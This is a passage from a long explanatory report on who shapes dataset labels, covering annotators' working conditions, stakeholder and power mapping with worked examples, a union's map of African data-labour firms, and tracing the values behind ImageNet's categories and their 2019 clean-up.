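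The counting could also serve a centre's own interests. One centre checked its work at its own expense, reported 99.5 per cent accuracy and used that figure to try to sell the client a dedicated quality team. Managers pushed back against hourly targets while asking the same clients for more work, which is unlikely to have strengthened their position.

### Do lawyers and doctors have more say?

Most of this fieldwork concerns people who label images or short texts, but requesters now buy other kinds of work too. Developers of language models need preference data, which are judgements about which of several model outputs is best. They also pay professionals to write example answers and grading criteria. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) found recruiters advertising up to $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys. bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes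 a mixed workforce of laid-off professionals, underemployed writers, people with a second job and recent graduates with advanced degrees.

Some of these people have far more control over the content than annotators in Sofia had. For *ProfBench* (2025), a set of professional tasks for testing models, 38 specialists from eight countries invented the tasks and wrote 15 to 60 grading criteria for each, so in effect they wrote the label scheme. Reviewers marked 41.4 per cent of the criteria as needing improvement, which could reflect careful editing, experts being overruled, or some of each. In *PolicyPad* (2025), researchers invited nine experts to workshops, where the experts sorted mental-health questions into categories and then drafted rules for how a model should respond.

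Experts also face pressure to agree with one another. *Thomson* (2026), a paper on the continual training of advanced models, includes a procedure for getting clinicians, financial analysts or lawyers to agree more closely when they label data. Its aim is similar to that of the meetings in Sofia, but it starts by looking for faults in the guidelines. The paper cites an analysis of guidelines for human evaluation in language research, which found that 77 per cent had at least one recurring flaw, such as an ambiguous definition.

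Expertise seems to help much less with the terms of the work. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a feature on a Chinese news site, describes a writer, under the pseudonym Katya, who lost work in content marketing to AI. She found a job through Mercor, which sells training data and reports that about 30,000 professionals work through it each week. She had to install monitoring software. Several hundred people on her project were writing sample questions, ideal answers and lists of criteria, but managers called the buyer only "the client". She enjoyed the work and thought it paid well, but the project stopped two days after she started, and a supervisor later announced that it was over.

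Katya helped define a good answer without knowing whose model would be trained on it or what the project was for. She was short of money and looking for somewhere to live, and she signed the contract at once. A lawyer with a full practice could presumably refuse such terms. This suggests that whether people can afford to leave matters at least as much as what they know, but one worker's story and some job advertisements aren't enough evidence to establish it.

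Campaigners have collected more evidence on ordinary data workers in richer countries. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, an advocacy report by the union Communications Workers of America and the organisation TechEquity, is based on a survey of 160 US data workers and 15 interviews. The median wage was 15 dollars an hour. Only 30 per cent said they were paid for time when no tasks were available, and 87 per cent said they regularly received tasks for which they lacked adequate training. More than half of those who worked to an estimated time per task felt it was often too short to do the task accurately.

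*This is Capitalism* (Luciana, 2026) describes similar pressure at outsourcing companies that serve Apple in Spain, based on a data worker's own experience and her interviews with colleagues. It is part of the Data Workers' Inquiry, in which data workers research their own workplaces with the open aim of changing them. Miceli is one of its editors, so it isn't fully independent of the earlier fieldwork. These sources have an interest in exposing bad conditions, but they also have access to people who might not speak candidly to a researcher their employer had let in.

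### When workers do shape the labels

The same studies contain exceptions. A company that was considering the Buenos Aires firm as a supplier sent it footage from a petrol station and let the team invent the vehicle categories. The team began with five, including cars and buses, and added others, such as pick-ups and SUVs, as it watched. Even then, a quality analyst said the team tried to guess what the client would value most. The 2022 paper describes what is probably the same job, in which workers chose Spanish names for vehicles, and reports that the researchers only once saw workers help to create categories.

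The firm's largest client was more cooperative and drafted instructions with the firm's managers and team leaders. On Clickrating, some tasks had room for substantial comments. Requesters on other platforms sometimes revised instructions after a task had gone wrong. One requester later added a label for people lying on benches or on the ground in street scenes. Workers in Buenos Aires also organised and won permanent contracts with a fixed salary, though this gave them no vote on the categories.

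Workers in Venezuela wrote Spanish guides to English instructions and shared them in online groups. The guides translated the categories, added examples and explained how to avoid a ban. The workers who wrote them influenced how others understood a task, and the requester may never have known the guides existed. But many guides were meant to keep workers close to the majority answer, so they probably made labels more uniform. Miceli and Posada found their Venezuelan interviewees through these groups, and workers outside them may have had less help.

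Some workers wanted less discretion. Several in Buenos Aires and Sofia found their work easier with clear instructions and fewer categories, and the petrol station team was uncomfortable with the ambiguity. Uniform labels also help in training. If half the annotators label police cars as ordinary cars, a model for a self-driving vehicle will not learn to distinguish the two clearly. Requesters need authority to settle such conventions, and the objection is mainly to their doing so without hearing from people who can see where a convention fails.

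Requesters can also leave a concept open instead of imposing their own definition. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) recounts that in 2022, researchers at Anthropic mostly let crowdworkers decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant when they compared answers. The researchers didn't filter workers by how often they agreed, because they hoped varied judgements would be valuable. Anthropic still chose the two words, selected workers partly for the sophistication of their conversations, and banned a few whose work it considered very poor.

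### In-house and scraped data

None of the three main field studies set out to describe data production in general, and their findings may not hold where a company employs its own annotators. Some requesters told Miceli and Posada that they preferred to keep work in-house when it required a familiarity with the data that develops only over time. An annotator who sits near the engineer can ask what a category is for, but an employee may also hesitate to contradict a boss. *A Longitudinal Study on Different Annotator Feedback Loops in Complex RAG Tasks* (2025) followed seven internal and 40 external annotators. Only some of the external group completed its survey, which the paper links to how the researchers communicated with them, so even a study designed to include both groups can collect less information from external annotators.

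Scraped data may have no annotators. A team that gathers captioned photographs from the web decides which sites to copy, which languages to keep and what its filters should remove. The people who wrote the captions received no instructions and did not know they were labelling anything. Power is still unequal in this case, but a record that covered only how the requester treated its annotators would leave that out.

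## How can a team map stakeholders and the power each one has?

Stakeholder analysis begins with the dataset. The team lists everyone who makes it, uses it, appears in it or is affected by it, and notes what each of them stands to gain or lose. This includes people whom a list of contract parties would miss, such as those who wrote captions for photographs on the web and never dealt with a requester. The team can then draw a power map, which shows who makes each decision, who gives advice, who only hears the result and who has no part. A small team could draft both in an afternoon, but checking them takes longer because the team has often forgotten the people most likely to spot a mistake.

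### Five groups and four questions

*Situated Data, Situated Systems* (Havens, Terras and colleagues, 2020) proposes a procedure for researchers who work with language data. It divides stakeholders into five groups: the researchers, the people who produced the data, the institutions that give access to it, the people it represents, and the people who use it. The team records whether each group is dominant or minoritised in the setting, meaning roughly whether the setting favours or harms its members, and notes any limits to that judgement. The same person can be dominant in one setting and minoritised in another. For example, a project manager at the Sofia firm could overrule a contractor about a photograph and still have no influence over the client.

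The researchers then work with representatives of all five groups through participatory action research, in which researchers and the people concerned study a situation together. They start from the perspective of minoritised people and answer four questions, which Havens and colleagues adapted from Niamh Moore's work on feminist community archives:

1. Who or what does the research include?
2. Who or what does it exclude?
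3. How will it define knowledge?
4. Who has agency, and who could gain it?

For the face photographs, the question about knowledge would be whether the client's list settles someone's ethnicity or whether that person's own answer counts too. Havens and colleagues want insights from every group to have equal weight, but this doesn't help much when two groups want different categories, because someone still has to choose. The record should name whoever makes that choice.

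When stakeholders are dead or impossible to reach, the team writes a data biography, which covers who collected the data, where, when, why and how they did so, where they stored the data, and who owns the data. A data biography can correct the team's assumptions about the past, but the people it describes can't object to the team's conclusions. Havens and colleagues also accept that the exercise may lead the team to build nothing, if the likely harms outweigh the benefits.

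The five groups suit a university project that studies existing text. They suit a commercial labelling project less well, because they have no separate group for funders, requesters or labelling firms, and annotators would probably share the "producers" group with the people who wrote the text. A team that buys labels would need to split that group before judging who is dominant in it.

### A catalogue that began in the sixteenth century

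Havens and colleagues tried the procedure on the online catalogue of the University of Edinburgh's archive. They wanted to find gender bias in its descriptions of letters, photographs and other holdings. The descriptions total about 967,000 words across 1,231 collections. The archive dates from the sixteenth century and some of its material from the first century AD, so many of the people concerned are long dead.

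The researchers held a group discussion with current staff, whose experience ranged from one year to more than twenty, and began a data biography to cover the people they couldn't reach. They published the first version of their power record as an appendix. In it, they listed themselves and current employees as included, and former employees, the people in the archive's records and most visitors as excluded. They wrote that they had agency because they were applying the software, and that the staff could gain some as partners in the research. They also hoped to empower people who do not identify as male, whom the staff considered underrepresented in the collections, and left a note to find examples of how the project would do that.

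This record is incomplete by the procedure's own standard. It lists the five groups without marking each one as dominant or minoritised, and the researchers had not yet found visitors to talk to. But readers can at least see whom the researchers had not asked. People in the catalogue also had one definite power, because the archive removes or anonymises information about them on request, and the researchers promised to do the same in their dataset.

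The project continued for several years. Havens, Terras and colleagues used 11,888 catalogue descriptions, which five people had coded for gendered and biased language, to train software that flags stereotypes and omissions (*Investigating the Capabilities and Limitations of Machine Learning for Identifying Bias*, 2025). Some cases are subtle. One description says that the doctor Susan Binnie Anderson, a young married woman with two small children, found it difficult to keep her career going and twice tried to return full-time, "but this just wasn't to be". None of the words is derogatory, but only some readers will see an assumption about mothers in it.

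The researchers then invited 14 members of the university's collections staff to a two-hour workshop on the software's results, and ten came. The staff regarded bias as inevitable and dependent on context. The researchers concluded that the software could broaden the staff's understanding of bias in the catalogue but could not reliably identify that bias. At the end, they asked the participants what they would want to share with visitors. Since all ten worked for the institution, even here visitors' interests came up only through the staff.

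### Influence and exposure to harm

A team with a long list of stakeholders has to decide whom to hear first. In 1997 the management researchers Ronald Mitchell, Bradley Agle and Donna Wood proposed that managers give most attention to stakeholders who seem to have all three of these attributes: the power to impose their will, a legitimate claim, and urgency, meaning that the claim is important and can't wait. They call a stakeholder with a legitimate and urgent claim but no power "dependent", because that stakeholder has to rely on someone more powerful to act on the claim.

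Suppose a bank uses a face recognition system trained on the Sofia photographs, and the system locks a customer out of her account. Her claim is legitimate and urgent, but she has no power over the company that made the system, so she is a dependent stakeholder. The client that ordered the photographs has all three attributes whenever it urgently wants something changed. Mitchell, Agle and Wood were mainly trying to describe how managers behave, and their description is plausible. But a team that used it to decide whom to consult about a dataset would give priority to the client.

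Value sensitive design, which Batya Friedman developed with colleagues before co-designing data statements, instead separates direct stakeholders, who use a system, from indirect stakeholders, who are affected by it without using it. If the bank's system lets a thief open an account with a stolen identity card, the card's owner is an indirect stakeholder. Havens and colleagues' five groups could miss her, because she neither uses the photographs nor appears in them. The distinction puts her on the list but doesn't settle how much weight her interests should have.

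Ranking people by exposure to harm can reverse their ranking by influence. The ranks below, with 1 the highest, are a rough judgement about the Sofia order, made only to illustrate this.

| Party | Influence over the five categories | Exposure to harm if the categories work badly |
|---|---|---|
| Client | 1 | 4 |
| Sofia firm | 2 | 3 |
| Contractors | 3 | 2 |
| People whom the system has to recognise | 4 | 1 |

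The client could lose a sale, and the firm could lose a client. Contractors could lose pay if someone rejects their work, and they have little to fall back on. A person the system fails to recognise may be unable to access their own money.

The order won't always reverse like this. Measured in euros, the client probably has the most at stake and would come first in both columns. It comes last in the right-hand column because that column ranks stakeholders by what a loss would mean to them. A team that ranks people this way should say so. The team can then look for people with little influence and high exposure, and talk to them before settling the categories.

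### From campaigns to datasets

Power mapping deals with the influence side of this comparison in more detail. Grassroots organisers use it to work out whom to pressure. CNTR's *Power Mapping*, a project page from a centre for technological responsibility at Brown University, lists the questions people usually answer when drawing a map: who can make or resist a change, how much power each of them has, what kind of power it is, and how they are related. Their power might be financial or political, for example, or come from a position in a supply chain. Within an organisation, the map is often a set of bubbles joined by lines, but it may be a geographical map when the people with power are spread across the world.

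Tenants who want repairs, for instance, might put their landlord in the middle of the map, then add the bank that lends to the landlord and the city inspector who can issue a fine. They may find that the inspector is easier to persuade than the landlord.

A campaign like this has one demand, so one diagram may be enough. A dataset results from many decisions, often with different people in charge, so a table with a row for each decision is easier to read. Tenants can also keep their map to themselves, whereas a dataset team would publish its map or at least show it to whoever is paying. A requester may not want to pay for a document that presents it as the opponent, as the tenants' map does the landlord.

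### An invented hate-speech dataset

In a hypothetical project, a foundation funds a university group to build a dataset of 20,000 social media posts, which developers will use to train software that detects hate speech. The university group is the requester. It buys the labels from a labelling firm, where three annotators label each post.

The table covers eight decisions. "Correction" means changing labels or removing posts after release, and the "disagreement rule" determines which label a post gets when its three annotators differ. An actor scores 3 for making a decision, 2 for being consulted, 1 for being informed and 0 for being absent.

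| Decision | Funder | Requester | Labelling firm | Annotators | People whose posts are labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Consulted (2) | Decides (3) | Informed (1) | Absent (0) | Absent (0) |
| Sources | Absent (0) | Decides (3) | Informed (1) | Absent (0) | Absent (0) |
| Categories | Absent (0) | Decides (3) | Consulted (2) | Informed (1) | Absent (0) |
| Instructions | Absent (0) | Decides (3) | Consulted (2) | Consulted (2) | Absent (0) |
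| Pay | Absent (0) | Consulted (2) | Decides (3) | Informed (1) | Absent (0) |
| Disagreement rule | Absent (0) | Decides (3) | Consulted (2) | Consulted (2) | Absent (0) |
| Release | Decides (3) | Consulted (2) | Informed (1) | Absent (0) | Absent (0) |
| Correction | Absent (0) | Decides (3) | Informed (1) | Absent (0) | Informed (1) |
| **Total** | **5** | **22** | **13** | **6** | **1** |

The requester scores 22 out of 24, which seems about right. The people who wrote the posts score 1, because a web page explains how they can ask the requester to remove something. But the annotators score higher than the funder, 6 to 5, which is badly misleading.

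Under the funder's contract, the requester may not release the dataset without the foundation's written approval. This veto lets the foundation undo the other seven decisions. Suppose one of the categories is hatred of migrants, and the foundation's director fears that donors will object to it. The director could refuse to approve the release until the requester drops the category. The foundation would then have settled the choice of categories, a decision from which the table marks it as absent. The foundation might not even need to refuse, because a requester who guesses what the director would dislike may leave the category out from the start. No email or meeting note would then show why.

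Marking every veto with a symbol and asking what each actor could stop is simpler than giving "release" more weight, which doesn't solve the problem. If release counts *w* times as much as any other decision, the funder's total is 2 + 3*w* and the requester's is 20 + 2*w*. The funder overtakes the requester only when *w* is greater than 18, and by then the totals reflect little except who decides on release.

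The scores have other weaknesses. Two consultations count for more than one decision, even though a requester can ignore the annotators both times. The scores also depend on how the team divides up the work. If it split "instructions" into "definitions" and "examples", the annotators could gain two points without gaining any influence.

A short note in the row for pay would make clear that the labelling firm decides what annotators earn only within a limit the requester sets. The requester pays the firm 12 cents a label, so an annotator who labels 60 posts an hour could earn at most 7.20 dollars an hour, even if the firm kept nothing for itself.

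The scores can't show which stakeholders lack a column. People attacked by hateful posts have an obvious interest in the categories, but they aren't among the five actors unless they wrote one of the posts. A team could add a column for them and find that they are absent from all eight decisions.

The words in the cells are therefore more useful than the numbers. A team could ask each actor to fill in a separate copy, then compare the copies. The requester might write "consulted" beside the instructions while the annotators write "informed", because they sent comments and heard nothing back. That disagreement would be worth recording, along with any evidence each side has.

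### A map drawn with a trade union

Workers can draw the map instead of the requester. Syrian annotators drew one in a workshop with researchers, and a union of African content moderators has helped to map a whole industry. Content moderators review what people post on social media, and companies can use their decisions to train software. Tech Policy Press' *Data Workers in Their Own Voices* traces the idea of asking workers to describe their own conditions back to 1880, when Karl Marx wrote a survey of 100 questions about the details of people's jobs.

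*Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (Pidoux, Tighanimine and colleagues, 2026) describes a seven-month project, from August 2024 to March 2025, between the African Content Moderators Union and PersonalData.IO, a non-governmental organisation. Five of the paper's eight authors are on the union's steering committee and had worked for the outsourcing companies Sama or Majorel. The two organisations agreed on how to divide the funding and met online every week.

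They began by agreeing on what to record about each company. Members then gathered information from company websites and their own experience, a data scientist put it into a consistent form, and the group discussed and improved the resulting map. The workers' knowledge was essential because companies change their names and often describe data work as "call centre services", so a search for labelling firms alone would miss some of them.

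The finished map covers 17 firms. Six have their headquarters in Africa, five in North America, four in Europe, and one each in the Middle East and South-East Asia. Ten have active operations in Africa, across 43 of the continent's 55 countries. The group found client information for only seven firms, and most of the clients it identified were North American or European.

The group also wrote a questionnaire, which the union sent out through its network. Of the 63 people who answered a question about problems at work, 52 said they feared reprisals for speaking up and 42 mentioned strict confidentiality agreements. That helps explain why outsiders know so little about who works for whom. But the survey had only 81 respondents, 67 of whom were unemployed at the time, and 62 of the 66 who gave a location were in Kenya. People who had lost their jobs may have been more willing to talk, or may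 have had worse experiences. Respondents also mentioned two platforms, Upwork and Remotasks, that are not on the map.

The map is good evidence that the industry is widespread in Africa, and it could help a requester find where its annotators might be. It doesn't show who writes label schemes or who can refuse a task. The project led to press coverage, and PersonalData.IO is extending the map with researchers in France and the United States, but drawing it didn't give the union much power of its own. Pidoux and colleagues report that problems with the local government have kept the union from registering formally, which blocks its access to independent funding. They also report that several of its spokespeople are on industry blacklists.

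### What an outsider can and can't see

Academics are mapping the same industry from outside. Brown University's *A New CNTR Project Aims To Increase AI's Transparency* (2026) announced a world map, based on an original dataset, showing where each labelling company's data workers are. The researchers invite questions and criticism. A university can probably cover more companies than a few former moderators could, but someone who has worked in a "call centre" is better placed to know what people do there.

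Both kinds of map depend on information that companies tend to keep private. Tech Policy Press' *Data Work Is Too Secretive. Big Tech Should Be Held Accountable* notes that large technology companies don't usually disclose which data-work companies they use. Even when these suppliers are known, the location of their headquarters can differ from where the work is done. SOMO, a Dutch organisation that researches multinational companies, counted 30 such suppliers and found that 20 have their headquarters in the United States, although much of the labour takes place in poorer countries. SOMO also linked Google and Microsoft to 15 suppliers each, so a requester of that size might need a separate map for every order.

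Maps also go out of date. Two of the union's committee members lost their jobs when their project moved from Sama to Majorel. After the move, a map from the month before would have shown the wrong employer for everyone on that project, so each version needs a date.

Informal influence is harder to map. A requester that didn't know about the Venezuelan workers' Spanish guides would have marked itself as the only party deciding the instructions. Workers might also prefer to keep such guides off the map, since a platform could ban them for sharing answers. A team should ask the workers before adding the guides.

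### When someone else writes your role

In the hate-speech table, the requester chose the actors and the decisions before anyone else saw it. In *Power to the People?*, Birhane, Isaac and colleagues (2022) raise a similar objection to the Data Cards Playbook, a set of activities and templates for teams writing data cards. The activities include identifying stakeholders, working out who will read the data card, and evaluating the finished documentation.

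Birhane and colleagues think such exercises can encourage reflexivity and build trust. But the Playbook's main purpose is to improve datasets and their documentation, so participants receive predefined roles and clear tasks and have little or no room to negotiate what the AI system is for. Somebody could still use a well-documented dataset to build computer vision that targets refugees.

They contrast this with a machine translation project by Masakhane, an online community for African languages in which more than 400 people from over 20 countries have taken part. The project had no entry requirements or fixed roles. The same person could contribute sentences, evaluate translations and help build a model. Members voted on the agendas for meetings. The project produced 46 benchmarks, mostly for translation from English into 39 African languages.

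That is a good argument for letting people choose their roles when they share a goal and give their time freely. It applies less well to annotators paid per item. If a requester invited them to move freely between labelling, design and evaluation without paying for the extra hours, they would lose money by accepting. A predefined role can also protect annotators. If an annotator's contract includes four paid hours for reviewing the categories, they can cite it if the requester skips the review. The criticism is strongest where a role limits in advance what people may question. A team could address part of it by leaving blank rows in the table for participants to add decisions, including whether to build the dataset at all.

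Participation also does little for people who have no say over the result. Birhane and colleagues quote Sherry Arnstein, who wrote in 1969 that "participation without redistribution of power is an empty and frustrating process". They worry that companies with more data and computing power could profit from Masakhane's open work while speakers of the languages it covers gain little.

Māori speakers in New Zealand dealt with that risk by keeping control of release. In 2018 they recorded and annotated 300 hours of their language in ten days. They then set their own rules for the data, kept the recordings away from outside companies, and insisted that any technology built from them primarily benefit Māori. The equivalent in the hate-speech table would be to move the funder's veto to the people whose posts are in the dataset. Their total would still be low, but nobody could publish the dataset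 without their consent.

It would be much harder to arrange for 20,000 posts by strangers. The Māori speakers had a shared language and institutions that could act for them, whereas people who appear in the same scrape may have nothing else in common. A requester could still give each poster the right to remove their own posts.

### Who took part, and who said no

A power map also depends on whom the team managed to reach. In *RelAItionship Building*, Kim, Balloli and colleagues (2025) reviewed 37 AI projects that used participatory methods and interviewed five researchers about how they recruit people. In most of the projects, the AI researchers or practitioners made the first contact, often through an organisation such as a charity. They tended to recruit people who would use the system or who supplied and labelled data. Some teams explained whom they had left out, such as one that built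 a tool for healthcare workers and did not recruit patients. Others gave so little detail that Kim and colleagues couldn't tell who had recruited the participants, or how.

All five researchers interviewed relied heavily on people they already knew when recruiting stakeholders. One said this makes recruitment easier but means talking to "the same people with the same interests". Writing to strangers had mixed results, and one interviewee's colleague emailed dozens of local nonprofits without starting a single collaboration. Another interviewee left out a whole group of stakeholders because the approvals needed to include them could have added years to the study, and later regretted it.

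Kim and colleagues contacted ten researchers they already knew of and interviewed the five who agreed, which is too few to show how common these problems are. They acknowledge that their own networks influenced the selection and that community groups might give a different account.

They recommend that researchers record which personal relationships led to a partnership, who funded the work, which institutions supported it, and who refused or never replied. For the invented hate-speech dataset, the requester might write that it contacted 40 people whose posts were in the sample, of whom three took part, six refused and 31 did not answer. A reader would then know that "consulted" in that column meant three people out of 40, and that the 40 were a tiny fraction of those affected.

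People's reasons for refusing matter too, when they are willing to give them. If someone refuses because the meeting is during working hours, the team can move it. Someone who objects to the whole project is giving a view on whether it should go ahead, which the team may not have asked about. Silence is harder to interpret, since the message may have gone to an old address or the person may distrust the university. The record should count refusals and silence separately and leave out names, because people who declined to take part probably don't want to appear in the documentation either.

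## How can a team trace whose values a dataset carries?

A power map can show that a client chose five ethnicities for its face photographs without showing what the client hoped to gain. To find that out, a team has to trace the categories back to the people who chose them and the reasons they gave. It can do the same for an instruction or an inclusion rule. "Value tracing" is a convenient name for several ways of doing this, not a standard method. Scheuerman, Weathington and colleagues (2023), by contrast, use "traceability" in *From Human to Data to Dataset* to mean the ability to follow one piece of data through a dataset's whole life. A wedding guest whose picture ended up in a face dataset would need traceability to find it, but she might learn from value tracing why somebody wanted wedding pictures.

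### Stated aims, implied aims and effects

A dataset carries a value when someone's choice about what to include, how to categorise it or what counts as good quality favours one aim over another. For example, a team that discards blurred photographs favours clean training examples over ones that resemble footage from a cheap security camera. Either aim can be reasonable, depending on what the model is for.

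The aims people state can differ from the aims their choices imply. Scheuerman, Denton and Hanna (2021), in *Do Datasets Have Politics?*, studied 114 publications about computer-vision datasets. Several dataset authors stressed that they were sharing their data with other researchers. Sixty-nine publications gave a web address for the data, but only 46 of the links still worked. Three datasets had a permanent identifier, and one was in an institutional repository. Most authors shared their data, but few arranged for it to last. They may have been sincere about sharing but had no money for upkeep.

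The effect of a choice on a trained model is a separate question, which the team has to answer by testing. A team might add many photographs of African faces because it cares about fairness, and still end up with a model that recognises those faces poorly because the new photographs were badly lit. The team should therefore record separately what people said they wanted, what their choices favoured and how the model performed when tested.

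### Reading what dataset authors write

Scheuerman and colleagues identified 487 datasets from about 50,000 computer-vision papers. They studied the 13 with more than 4,000 citations and a random sample of 100 others, keeping the proportions of datasets about faces, bodies and everything else. The publications date from 1994 to 2020.

They coded this material in two ways. For 95 variables, they noted what the authors had reported, such as whether annotators received any pay. They also picked out statements that treated a feature of the data as good or bad, with words such as "accurate" or "realistic", and grouped these statements into themes. They concluded from both that the field favours four values at the expense of four others.

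| Favoured | Neglected | Some of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | Care | Of 63 publications that used human annotators, 4 report on their pay |
| Universality | Context | Authors claim comprehensive coverage but rarely discuss where images of objects came from |
| Impartiality | Positionality | Authors claim unbiased data but don't describe their own social or professional position |
| Model work | Data work | 97 of 114 publications present a new algorithm, while 15 deal only with the dataset |

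Some passages are more revealing than the counts. One team reported that labelling through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks, cost less than 250 dollars in total. Another team wanted photographs of faces before and after plastic surgery, but found that people were reluctant to share them for privacy reasons, so it took them from the web instead. That is strong evidence that the second team put efficiency over care, because the researchers knew about the objection and worked around it.

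The preference for model work has the best numerical support because the count compares two kinds of work in the same papers. But the preference may reflect what conferences accept as much as what authors care about. Scheuerman and colleagues acknowledge these incentives, so a team tracing this value should look at reviewers as well as authors. Scheuerman and colleagues also describe exceptions. The creators of CAFE, a dataset of children's facial expressions, obtained the parents' consent and went through ethics review, and the creators of a fisheries dataset designed it for one specific use.

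A team can try a small version of this on its own draft record by underlining every word of praise and asking what standard each one refers to. In the Sofia order, "accurate" labels would mean labels that matched the client's list.

### From a dictionary to ImageNet

A publication about a dataset shows how its authors justified their choices, but some of those choices may be decades older than the dataset. *Bringing the People Back In* (Denton, Hanna and colleagues, 2020) therefore proposes studying datasets through genealogy, a method taken from Foucault that traces how a practice formed and which circumstances could have turned out differently. Denton and colleagues ask how developers explain their decisions, how a dataset came about, how it became an authority in its field, and how people collect and label data today.

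Denton, Hanna and colleagues applied the method to ImageNet in *On the Genealogy of Machine Learning Datasets* (2021), reading its creators' papers, slides and talks. ImageNet is a collection of about 14 million labelled images that helped make neural networks the dominant approach in machine learning. Its categories come from WordNet, a database of English words that the psychologist George Miller developed in the 1980s. WordNet groups words with the same meaning and arranges the groups in a hierarchy, where a greyhound is a kind of dog and a dog is a kind of mammal.

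Fei-Fei Li, then a junior professor at Princeton, learned from the linguist Christiane Fellbaum about an abandoned plan to find one picture for every concept in WordNet. Li decided to collect many pictures for each concept. Her team searched the web for them and paid workers on Mechanical Turk to check the results. The resulting dataset, ImageNet, took 2,832 categories of people from WordNet, including racial and sexual slurs.

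A trace of the slurs in ImageNet should cover both their source, WordNet, and the ImageNet team's use of them to label photographs of strangers. A dictionary has good reason to include a slur, because people use the word and a reader may need to look it up. That reason doesn't apply to labeling a stranger's photograph.

In 2009 the ImageNet team removed categories that WordNet marked as offensive, but missed many others. In 2019 Kate Crawford and the artist Trevor Paglen drew attention to categories such as "Bad Person" and "Drug Addict", and released an app that applied ImageNet's labels to people's faces. Denton and colleagues recount that five days later, ImageNet's creators removed about half of the images of people from their site.

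In *Towards Fairer Datasets*, members of the ImageNet team (Yang, Qinami and colleagues, 2019) then described a more systematic clean-up. They asked 12 graduate students to flag any category that was offensive in itself or could offend if wrongly applied to someone, such as a religion. Crowdworkers then rated from 1 to 5 how easily they could picture each remaining category. The team recommended against training models on any category with an average rating below 4.

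| | Categories of people | Images |
|---|---|---|
| Before the clean-up | 2,832 | 1,177,284 |
| Flagged as unsafe | 1,593 | 600,040 |
| Flagged as hard to picture | 1,081 | 443,547 |
| Remaining | 158 | 133,697 |

The clean-up also involved value judgements. The team removed "orphan" and "Zen Buddhist" because it preferred losing a harmless category to keeping one that might hurt somebody. It removed "vegetarian" because crowdworkers found it hard to picture, which seems right, since nobody can tell from a portrait what a person eats. But "daughter" scored 5.0 because people picture a daughter easily, even though a photograph of a woman doesn't show whose daughter she is. Yang and colleagues noticed this mismatch but used the measure anyway because language researchers had established ways of collecting it.

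Luccioni and Crawford (2024), in *The Nine Lives of ImageNet*, object to labelling identity from a photograph at all. They call it "automated essentialism" because it treats identity as fixed and visible. They also complain that Yang and colleagues never defined "safe". That is a little harsh, since the team did define an unsafe category and warned that a safe one may still be unethical to infer from a picture. But their definition concerns words and leaves out the people in the pictures. "Sleeper" passed as safe, although its images include strangers asleep on trains who didn't know they were being photographed.

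The official 2021 version left out all 2,674 flagged categories. Luccioni and Crawford found that it still contained 25,593 images from removed categories under other labels. For example, some images once labeled "lover" were now labeled "bosom". They also checked 65 models in a popular library and found that only one was trained on the cleaned version, though 20 were newer than it. Knowing Machines' *9 Ways To See A Dataset* adds that biases from the old categories can persist even when developers later adapt a model to different ones. That is plausible, but the survey of 65 models only checked which data they were trained on, not what they had learned.

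### Tracing "bridegroom"

A team can trace a single category in five steps by identifying the label, the rule behind it, who wrote the rule, the reason they gave, and the alternative they rejected. "Bridegroom" is a good category to try because it remained after the clean-up. It is also one of only three kinds of people in the widely used 1,000-category ImageNet subset. The other two are "scuba diver" and "baseball player", and Luccioni and Crawford call the three "somewhat inscrutable".

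1. Label: A photograph of a man in a dark suit beside a woman in white has the label "bridegroom", which WordNet defines as a man who has recently been married.
2. Rule: Workers saw the word, its definition, a link to Wikipedia and a set of images, and clicked every image that contained a bridegroom. An image entered the dataset if enough workers agreed.
3. Author: WordNet's compilers wrote the category and its definition. The ImageNet team adopted both and wrote the rule for workers.
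4. Stated reason: The team wanted to illustrate English nouns on a large scale, so "bridegroom" came in with the rest. In 2019 it stayed because the students had not flagged it and it scored a perfect 5.0 for ease of picturing.
5. Rejected alternative: For the labelling, the team considered Princeton undergraduates, who would have needed 19 years, and software assistance, which would have limited the labels to what software could then recognise. For the category, Yang and colleagues wondered whether "bridegroom" was full of cultural assumptions but kept it. They also asked whether "a person interacting with a basketball" might be better than "basketball player". The equivalent here would be "a man in wedding clothes".

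ImageNet's bridegroom category can be traced to the team's decision to cover a dictionary, which spared them from justifying each word. Nobody specifically decided that a computer should recognise newly married men. Search engine results then largely determined what a bridegroom looks like in ImageNet, and Yang and colleagues call the resulting pictures culturally biased.

A model they trained recognised only 40 per cent of its test images of bridegrooms, which they attribute mainly to confusion with a second WordNet category, also called "bridegroom", for a man taking part in his own marriage ceremony. To measure the effect of the cultural bias, a team would need a different test, such as comparing the model's accuracy on weddings in Nigeria and in the United States.

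### Comparing versions of the instructions

Revising a rule often reveals a preference that was hard to see in the original. In 2009, the ImageNet team relied on WordNet's warnings to decide which categories to exclude. In 2019, it relied on the judgement of 12 students and told them to flag anything doubtful. Comparing the two versions shows that the team changed both who judged a category and which kind of mistake it most wanted to avoid.

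The labelling procedure has changed as well. The original workers looked for one concept at a time and ignored the rest of the picture. In 2020 Lucas Beyer and colleagues relabelled part of the data and allowed several labels for each image. About 3,500 images ended up with no label, according to Luccioni and Crawford. Several labels describe a crowded photograph better than one does, but they make models harder to score.

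Labeling instructions also convey the requester's views, so a team that buys labels should keep every version, with its date, its author and the reason for any change. Without the reason, comparing versions can be ambiguous. For example, a requester who added a label for people lying on benches in street scenes may have been thinking about road safety, or may just have had complaints from confused annotators.

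The team can also measure how much a revision to the instructions changes the labels. Suppose that in the invented hate-speech project, the first version counts any insult to migrants as hateful, and the second counts only insults that mention where they come from. Annotators label the same 500 posts under both versions, and 40 labels change. Some labels would have changed anyway, because people aren't perfectly consistent. If 15 change when annotators apply the first version twice, the new wording probably accounts for about 25 changes, or 5 per cent of the posts. The team could then read the posts whose labels changed to see which insults the requester had decided to tolerate.

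### Sorting preference data by value

Preference data may seem the most direct place to look for values, because it records which answer somebody judged better. In *Value Imprint*, Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024) tried to classify such data by value. They searched nine journals, mostly in philosophy and ethics, for the phrase "human value", kept 120 articles and grouped the values in them into seven categories. Five researchers then assigned one category to each of 6,501 conversations from a dataset Anthropic had published. Each conversation in the dataset has two versions, one with the answer an annotator chose and one with the answer they rejected.

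The researchers used these labels to train RoBERTa, a language model, which then classified all of that dataset and two others. People checked 500 of its classifications and found 84 per cent correct. The table gives the shares for the two most common categories in the hand-labelled sample and for the rarest.

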